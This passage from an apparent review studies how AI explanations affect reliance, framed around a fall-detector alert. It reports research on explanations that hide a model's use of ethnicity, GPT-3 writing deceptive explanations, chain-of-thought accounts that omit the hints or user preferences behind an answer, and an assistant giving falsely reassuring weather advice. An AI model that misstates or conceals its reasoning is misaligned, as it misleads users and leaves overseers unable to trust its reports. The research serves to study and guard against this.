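| Unfaithful reason for a right output | "Sudden drop in the kitchen." Her mother fell in the hallway, and the hallway sensor triggered the alert. | A conflict with other evidence, such as a kitchen sensor that shows no activity. Noticing it may lead her to dismiss a real fall. |
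| Reason chosen to hide something | "Refused because of a short payment history." The model mainly used the applicant's ethnicity. | Almost nothing from one notice. She would need to compare many decisions or test the model. |
| Fluent text written to convince | "The pattern clearly shows a serious fall. Every minute counts." | Whether the text gives any facts, whether they support the conclusion, and whether they contradict each other. |

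The cases can overlap, since a lender could also hide its real reason behind persuasive text.

Readers often cannot tell from an explanation that an output is wrong. In a 2022 survey reported in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024), 139 people, many with a university background, saw photographs overlaid with heat maps of the areas that had influenced an image classifier. They knew what each photograph showed but not what the classifier had answered, and judged whether its answer was right. Across five kinds of heat map, they judged correctly 53% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 70% with the classifier's confidence scores.

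Some heat maps mostly made people more trusting or more suspicious. People shown Grad-CAM heat maps accepted 78% of the right answers but recognised only about 42% of the wrong ones. With SHAP heat maps, people accepted only 34% of the right answers but recognised 78% of the wrong ones.

### Wrong reasons for right answers

An unfaithful reason can do harm even when the output is right, because a bad reason can lead people to reject the output. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* with 160 people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants answered 20 yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether the person had cut an orange on a plate. For three of the four groups, a system suggested answers and was right on 16 of the 20 questions.

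One group worked without the system, and another saw only its answers. A third group saw the answers and the system's explanations for them, which marked the relevant parts of the video and listed the actions, objects and places the system had detected. The last group saw the same answers with explanations the system had produced for other questions.

People who saw accurate explanations made fewer errors than people who saw only the system's answers. People who saw mismatched explanations made more errors than the answers-only group, and even more than people without the system. They also agreed with the system less often. On yes-or-no questions, errors can rise while agreement falls only if people reject more of the system's right answers, so the mismatched explanations caused underreliance.

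Nourani and colleagues think people lost trust in the system and dismissed its answers quickly. The explanations may also have led them to look at the wrong part of the video. Someone who jumps to a marked scene and sees no orange might conclude that nobody cut one. The experiment cannot separate these causes, but the groups did not differ significantly in how accurate they thought the system was, so a general loss of trust is not the only plausible cause.

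The researchers checked that none of the mismatched explanations happened to be useful, so many of them probably looked wrong. A false explanation that sounds right might not make anyone reject a correct alert, but it could cause trouble later. If the daughter repeatedly reads that the kitchen sensor detected her mother's movements when it was actually the hallway sensor, she won't worry when the hallway sensor stops working.

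### A biased model with an innocent explanation

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied explanations that hide what a model does. They built a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The model used race and gender, which the law students they surveyed thought such a model should not use. It did not use past time in jail or past failures to appear in court, which the students wanted it to use. Lakkaraju and Bastani then generated three global explanations, each a set of if-then rules that imitated the model, and controlled which inputs the rules contained.

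In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The actual rules, with race and gender | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and court record | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four inputs | 70% |
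| Explanation with jail and court record but not race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people. Judging from the percentages, one of eleven students trusted the model after seeing its actual rules, compared with eight of nine who saw the most misleading explanation. A gap this large would very rarely occur by chance, but groups this small give only a rough idea of its true size. The students were also answering a hypothetical question, and none had to use the model in court.

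The misleading rules gave the same prediction as the model in about 98% of cases. Researchers call this rate of agreement "fidelity", but an explanation with high fidelity can still misrepresent how the model decides. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone from one ethnic group and approves everyone else, and that all members of this group live in District 9, where nobody else lives. The rule "refuse applicants from District 9" then matches every decision without mentioning ethnicity. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can hide an input in this way.

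No reader could discover the problem from the rules alone, but someone with access to the model could change only the applicant's ethnicity and see whether the answer changes. In a follow-up, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated people of different races, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to show how well such exploration works, but it gives readers a way to find what a single explanation leaves out.

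A refused applicant usually sees only the decision on her own application. This is a reason to give her, or someone acting for her, other people's scores, as the expert in the Austrian credit case proposed.

### Text written to convince

Language models can easily produce a specific reason for a false claim. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people in the United States to rate how true 20 statements were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some rated news headlines and others rated trivia. After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict, either alone or with a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

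A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The verdict therefore caused most of the damage.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, though they had not planned this comparison. This may be partly because people whose first rating was roughly right had little reason to change it when an honest explanation supported it.

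Some readers noticed bad logic. An explanation might call the headline "Mayor closes library" true because the mayor has often criticised libraries, which does not show that he closed one. Readers believed false headlines 0.35 points less after explanations with gaps like this than after explanations whose verdict followed from the reason. The gaps made no significant difference to belief in true headlines. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

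Checking an explanation's logic does not help when the logic is valid but the facts are invented. Even the researchers seem to have made a factual mistake. One of their trivia examples treats the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels an explanation deceptive for saying the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are orange. The main results do not depend on this example, but it shows how easily people who are looking for errors can miss a false label.

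The experiment measured beliefs, not whether people shared the headlines or acted on them. The researchers selected the explanations for quality, so the results show the effect of the best deceptive text rather than typical deceptive text. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3 and can probably write more convincing text.

Explanations can increase reliance even when they aren't written to deceive or persuade. In the experiment on incomes and course results that Marusich and colleagues published in May 2026, GPT-4o wrote explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Only the neutral text led people to follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did, although the researchers had expected the extremely persuasive text to have the most effect. The persuasive text came close, but the extremely persuasive text had less effect, perhaps because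 people noticed the exaggeration. None of the styles made decisions more accurate.

In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases in which the prediction was wrong. People who saw only the prediction followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they could partly tell them apart. An explanation may have weakened that ability by giving people reasons to ignore their doubts. People also took longer to decide after reading the extreme text, even though timing started only once the whole explanation had appeared.

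Generated text can also make people feel that they understand a system. In August 2026, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts and heat maps that explained models' outputs, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The text raised average agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

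Both results describe what participants perceived. The participants took no test of understanding and made no decisions, so the study cannot show whether they understood more or whether their trust was deserved.

Truss and colleagues had instructed the language model to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. So as well as an explanation of the heat map, participants shown a circuit board read how much heat maps had helped the inspectors in the Siemens factory experiment. Some people may have trusted the prediction more because of that endorsement, without understanding the heat map any better.

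### Does a model's stated reasoning match what drove its answer?

If a language model judges the sensor readings itself, the daughter may see the model's own account of its reasoning. Many models write such an account, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often test whether this account is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the model then switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

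In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model, they acknowledged 39.7% to 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers.

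A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Many people read only the answer, so they would miss an acknowledgement that appeared only in the reasoning. The rates depend on how researchers classify the text. According to Young, three methods applied to the same cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

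Assistants that read a user's emails and notes can pick up hints that the user never typed into the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as being politically conservative, either in the user's message or through a tool that retrieves documents. When the answers matched the preference, every model was less likely to record a decision to tailor its answer if the information had come through the tool. The same happened if the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary.

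Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. An assistant that had read the daughter's complaints about false alarms could therefore play down the next alert without mentioning those complaints. However, Gema and colleagues did not test alerts, and the models' answers followed the preferences only about half the time.

Researchers disagree about what the hint test proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reproduces the usual result. The test classed at least 80% of cases as unfaithful for every task, model and type of hint. But the paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because an account can be incomplete without being false. This distinction matters less to a reader, because an incomplete account can still mislead them if it omits what decided the answer.

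A model's written reasoning also seems more reliable for some tasks than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as it might in a long calculation. Other work it cites found that models often keep writing after reaching an answer. Judging three sensor readings probably takes few written steps, so a fluent account of that judgement deserves some caution.

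Developers can test a stated reason. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning, then checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a model attributes a fall alert to four minutes without movement, a developer can add some movement to the readings and run the model again. If the model still reports a fall, the lack of movement was not decisive. The daughter cannot run this test at 02:14, but the company that sells the system could run it on thousands of old alerts.

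### A calm answer from an assistant that could not see the warning

An assistant can also give misleading advice because it lacks the most important fact. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested this with 69 cases from October 2026 in which the US National Weather Service had issued an alert. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, advised people in each place on how to prepare.

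Without the alert data, 26 of the 69 answers were falsely reassuring, compared with none of the 69 with the data. In these 26 answers, the model described conditions as calm or unremarkable, or found no immediate threat, although it never explicitly denied that there was an alert. When instructed to disclose that it could not see live alerts, the model did so in only 12 answers, and 31 others were still falsely reassuring.

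A model that never received a warning may reach a wrong conclusion and still explain it faithfully, because it may really have relied on the mild weather at that moment. People cannot discover the missing warning by reading the explanation, however carefully they read it. Fadurudeen recommends that assistants distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked". A fall detector needs the same distinction, because "no fall detected" is reassuring only if the sensors are working.

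Supplying the alert data alone did not prevent false alarms. In 32 other cases with no official alert, the model with only basic instructions still reported some danger in 28, and almost always rated it as minor. With the finished product's fuller instructions, it reported no danger in any of the 32.

Fadurudeen built the product and rated all the answers alone. He also changed the rating scheme after a first round, which lowered the finished product's rate of false reassurance from 9.1% to zero. The study tested the model's answers and had no human participants, so it does not show whether anyone would have ignored a storm.

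### When generated explanations help

Generated explanations can help people accept correct answers. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 adults in the United States answered eight factual questions with help from an imaginary AI that was right half the time. When the AI was right and gave no sources, people gave the same correct answer 78.2% of the time if it included an explanation, compared with 67.2% if it did not.

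This does not mean people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Mishra and colleagues give the same warning about their used-car experiment.

Explanations can still give readers something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. A reader could reject that answer by comparing the two numbers, without any outside knowledge.

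Links to sources helped people resist wrong answers in the same experiment. In an earlier part of the study, participants used ChatGPT and talked through their decisions. They submitted a correct answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT 11 times, and they had checked its sources in seven of those cases. But in four of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

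A citation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the model's answer 92% of the time without a supporting citation and only 35% of the time with one. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole gap. Laypeople would usually be less able than these physicians to tell whether a cited medical paper supports the answer.

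## How can one show that an explanation changes real outcomes?

Most participants in the experiments described so far decided on invented or past cases, such as a used car shown online, and nothing happened to anyone if they were wrong. But a daughter who ignores a real alert may find her mother on the floor the next morning. An explanation might affect her decision more or less than it affected theirs, or not at all.

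### What changes when decisions matter

Online participants earn little, and often the same amount however good their decisions are. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which paid online workers made decisions with AI. Between 36 and 41 of the papers mentioned only a flat fee (the review's counts differ slightly). Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb, and only 12 papers discussed how pay might have affected the results.

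Low pay could by itself produce overreliance. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person accepts advice when

system's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort of deciding alone / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

In the standard version of their experiment, a correct answer about a distorted image paid 6 pence. Suppose that deciding alone takes effort worth one penny and wrong answers cost nothing. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should then accept advice from any system that is right at least 63% of the time. If a correct answer paid £6, the system would have to be right 79.8% of the time. Some of the overreliance in online experiments may therefore be a sensible way to save effort on a task that pays little.

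Holstein and colleagues tested how bonuses affect reliance on an AI with 180 people, who made decisions about images and saw the AI's confidence but no explanations. A bonus for deciding alone when the AI was unsure reduced overreliance and improved results. When the bonus applied to any image, people pursued it at the expense of accuracy.

Even ten cents can change behaviour. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer, and the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, some of the 843 participants won ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one:

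| | No money at stake | Ten cents per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI for advice (out of six questions) | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Answered correctly with AI available | 11% | 16% |
| Declined to answer with AI available | 2% | 8% |
| Declined to answer without AI | 32% | 41% |

People with money at stake relied on the AI somewhat less, but they still declined far less often than people without the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues varied the advice rather than explanations, and how people act with ten cents at stake is a poor guide to how they would treat a fall alert. The few earlier experiments that varied rewards also had mixed results. In the review by Kaur and colleagues, one found that rewards affected overreliance, and another found that they did not affect laypeople's trust.

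Stakes can also make people avoid explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants used an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, people were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. According to Altiorem's summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, one group received a fixed bonus of $0.50 and another could earn $1.00 if the borrower repaid. The group whose bonus depended on repayment asked for the prediction more often, but was 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

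Chan calls this wilful ignorance, because people who don't know why a recommendation is profitable can follow it with a clear conscience. The effect faded when the explanations were presented as purely financial. A clerk whose pay depends on repayment may have the same motive to stay ignorant, and an experiment that shows everyone the explanation could not detect it.

Researchers also choose how often the system is wrong. Many of the systems in earlier sections erred in a quarter or half of cases, because studying rare errors takes many more participants. People may learn to be wary within minutes when errors are that frequent, but someone whose detector errs once every few months gets little practice at handling errors.

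### Seven weeks with a heating system under attack

People at home can choose not to open an explanation. For *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024) installed a smart radiator valve in ten English households in early 2023. Its app, Squid, used a very simple model to learn from the 18 participants' adjustments how warm they wanted a room at different energy prices. The model estimated the temperature they would choose if energy were free and how much they would lower it as the price rose.

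Squid explained this with a chart of temperature against price, a gauge of price sensitivity, a log of notifications, and a page of four detailed charts. After three weeks of normal use, the researchers simulated six attacks on each household over four weeks, all meant to make the room colder. Two attacks fed the system false temperature adjustments, two did the same but hid the entries from the log, and two tripled the energy price for five hours. Participants knew that attacks would come but not when.

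Participants made little use of the explanations. After the first three weeks, they ranked six of the app's features from 1 (least used) to 6 (most used), and the detailed charts averaged 1.46 and the notifications 2.15. They used the notifications much more once the attacks began, but still rarely opened the detailed charts. One participant said that a chart "doesn't tell me to do anything".

People often scanned the notifications for adjustments they had not made, but did not consider the content of the messages. Scanning could reveal the first kind of attack, but not the second, which left no such entries, or the third, which changed only the price. Someone who read the log closely could have found signs of all three, including unexpected temperatures and prices.

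The gauge caused misreadings. Its red areas meant that price sensitivity was outside the usual range, which either an attack or the household's own adjustments could cause. One participant took a red reading as proof of an attack, while two others realised that their own changes could have moved the needle. The gauge still helped another participant notice a hidden attack when the log showed nothing.

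One explanation prevented a false alarm. A participant found the temperature set to 15°C and suspected an attack, but then she checked the chart, saw that the system would choose 15°C at a price of about 30 pence, and correctly concluded that nothing was wrong. Two participants also worked out that a price attack was under way because they understood how the system responded to prices.

These examples show what explanations can do in a home, but not how often they do it. McAreavey and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations, and they had to rely on what people said they used because they had accidentally contaminated the records of page visits. The households were middle class, almost all participants had higher education, and the team recruited nine of the ten households through personal contacts. Participants were also trained and received a £10 voucher for each attack they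 diagnosed, so ordinary customers would probably look at the explanations even less. But the energy prices were simulated and only one radiator was at risk, which gave people little reason to care.

### Field trials that measured outcomes

Few field trials vary an explanation and measure the outcome, and those described here involve employees. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, measured loan defaults at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators who received only explanations, or only a large amount of information, did not improve on the machine's decisions. Evaluators who received both reduced the default rate below what the machine achieved alone. Lu and Zhang believe the combination made evaluators rethink cases and notice details that could correct the machine's mistakes. The daughter has almost no information besides the alert, so this result may not apply to her.

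Explanations can also do worse in the field than their designers expect. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two models that advised a fashion company's staff on how many products to send to each shop. The models were about equally good, but when staff were very uncertain, they followed the uninterpretable one more often and performed better with it. Interviews suggested that staff rejected good advice from the interpretable model because they overestimated how well they understood it.

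Other field trials have measured real outcomes, but they tested something other than explanations. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question an AI's recommendations. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a European savings bank to test whether customers benefit when a human adviser is involved alongside the AI. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive cases from managers or from an algorithm. The algorithm lowered the share of cases completed on time by five percentage points, while suggested completion dates raised it by about four.

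None of these trials compared the same alert with and without a reason among ordinary people and then tracked the consequences. The Chrome experiment came closest in method because it compared warnings during everyday browsing, but it measured how many people turned back rather than how many avoided an attack.

### A trial for an explained alert

A trial of fall alerts could randomly assign families to receive an alert alone, the same alert with a reason, or the alert with the raw sensor readings. All three versions would have the same layout and sound. Comparing the second and third would show whether a reason has any effect beyond the facts it contains. Randomizing families is better than randomizing single alerts, because a family member who learns from one explanation will remember it when the next alert comes without one.

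Before the trial starts, the researchers should state what they expect each reason to make people do. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, offer a catalogue for this purpose, linking 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. They asked nine doctors and five teachers to work through a scenario with a mock AI system and describe what they would do. For example, participants said that knowing which variables the system had used would lead them to compare its output with what they knew, or to consult someone else.

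The catalogue includes mental actions, such as recognising an option, as well as actions taken with the system or in the outside world. Mental actions made up 2,190 of about 2,660 mentions, so a trial that recorded only trips and phone calls would miss most of what the participants said they would do. But a trial that counted "understood the situation" as a success could show a benefit even if nobody got help sooner. It is therefore best to treat mental actions as steps towards a visible one. The catalogue comes from professionals discussing imaginary cases, so families may respond differently.

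For the fall alert, the researchers could write down expectations like these:

| Reason | Expected action | Sign that the reason has failed |
|---|---|---|
| "Only the hallway sensor responded." | Phone before driving over | Going back to sleep without phoning |
| "Sudden drop, then four minutes without movement." | Wake the neighbour or leave at once | Waiting for another alert |
| "The wristband triggered this alert." | Phone wherever the mother is | Driving to an empty flat |

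Registering such a plan publicly makes it harder to choose a measure after the fact to make the results look good. Chan (2025) registered the plan for the loan study in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, which describes both payment schemes and the decision participants would make.

The trial also needs to find out which alerts were real, including those that people ignored. A call centre could phone the flat ten minutes after every alert and send help if nobody answered. This would protect the mother and reveal falls that the daughter had dismissed. The researchers would compare what families did in the first ten minutes. The call centre would probably reduce differences in injuries, and families who knew about it might take alerts less seriously, so the results would apply best to services with a similar backup.

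A comprehension check should come after the decision, perhaps the next day. Asking the daughter what the reason meant before she acts would make her study it, and a field trial should avoid forcing that attention. The questions should include some that can't be answered from the reason. If the researchers send the questions to only a random half of the families, they can also see whether being asked changes how people respond to later alerts.

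The comparison should include everyone who received a version of the alert, even those who never read the reason. Over the following year, the researchers would record how long each person who fell waited for help, any injuries or unnecessary trips, and whether the family switched the alerts off.

### How many alerts it would take

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They also usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference, in either direction, where there is none. To compare two percentages p₁ and p₂, written as fractions, they then need approximately

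cases per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose a reason raises the share of false alerts that people correctly dismiss from 60% to 70%. Detecting that change requires 353 false alerts per group by the formula, or 356 by a slightly more exact version. The table also applies the more exact version to missed events and includes the pooled difference from Haag's meta-analysis.

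| Effect to detect | Needed per group |
|---|---|
| Correct dismissals rise from 60% to 70% | 356 false alerts |
| Missed events rise from 2% to 4% | About 1,140 real events, or 11,400 alerts if one in ten is real |
| Decisions improve by 0.09 standard deviations | About 1,940 people |

The first two rows matter most when read together. A trial that stopped at 356 false alerts per group would include only about 40 real falls per group. People would miss about one of those 40 whether the miss rate was 2% or 4%, so the trial could show a clear benefit and have almost no chance of detecting that missed falls had doubled.

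That doubling could outweigh the benefit. Among 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are real, the extra dismissals avoid 90 unnecessary checks but miss two more falls. If a missed fall is 50 times as bad as a check, those two falls do as much harm as 100 checks, or 98 after subtracting the two checks that the daughter no longer makes. The reason would leave families slightly worse off, even though they correctly dismissed more false alerts.

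These numbers assume that the cases are independent, but alerts from one family are not, since one daughter may always get up and another never. If each family receives one alert a month, 33 families would produce 356 false alerts in a year. A common correction multiplies the required number by

1 + (alerts per family − 1) × correlation between alerts in the same family

With about 11 false alerts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between alerts in the same family, the trial would need twice as many false alerts, from about 65 families per group. Detecting the rise in missed events would take about 950 families per group. Correcting for the correlation barely changes that second figure, because most families would have only one or two real falls.

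A single supplier of fall detectors might struggle to recruit that many, though several could combine their data. A trial of phishing warnings would be easier, since browser makers have recorded tens of millions of responses to warnings. But it would be difficult to find out afterwards which warnings were right and who lost money.

### Language models instead of participants

Researchers who cannot recruit thousands of people may want to simulate them with AI models. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested whether 14 models that can read text and images would rank explanations in the same order as people had in five earlier studies. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed, averaged 0.65 across all five studies and 0.67 for the one on reliance.

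An average of 0.67 is less impressive than it sounds because the reliance study compared only three conditions, and half of their six possible orders score at least 0.5 against the correct one. Nine of the 14 models scored exactly 0.5, meaning they swapped two neighbouring conditions. The margin of error extended below zero for six models. In another of the studies, on improving a model's training data, two Claude models ranked the explanations closer to the reverse of the human order than to the human order.

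The reliance test also could not isolate the effect of explanations, because no condition gave advice without one. The models made decisions either with no AI advice or with advice and one of two kinds of explanation. Two of the other studies measured a stated intention, such as how willing someone would be to follow a plan for getting a loan.

Kenny and colleagues show why a model that estimates how accurately people decide can rank two versions correctly even if its scores are wrong. The ranking is correct if the model's errors for the two versions differ by less than the human averages do. Suppose people decide correctly 71% of the time with an explanation and 70% without. A model that overestimates these figures by one and three points respectively will produce 72% and 73%, and wrongly favour the version without the explanation. Explanations usually change accuracy by only about a point,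 so errors this small could easily reverse the result.

Even a correct ranking would not show how many falls people miss, which is what a supplier most needs to know. Kenny and colleagues suggest using models alongside other measures and to help choose which explanations to test on people, but do not expect models to replace user tests. For instance, a model could help reduce ten possible wordings of a fall alert to two. But the researchers put the explanation in the model's instructions, so the model always receives it, whereas most people in the Squid study did not open the detailed charts.
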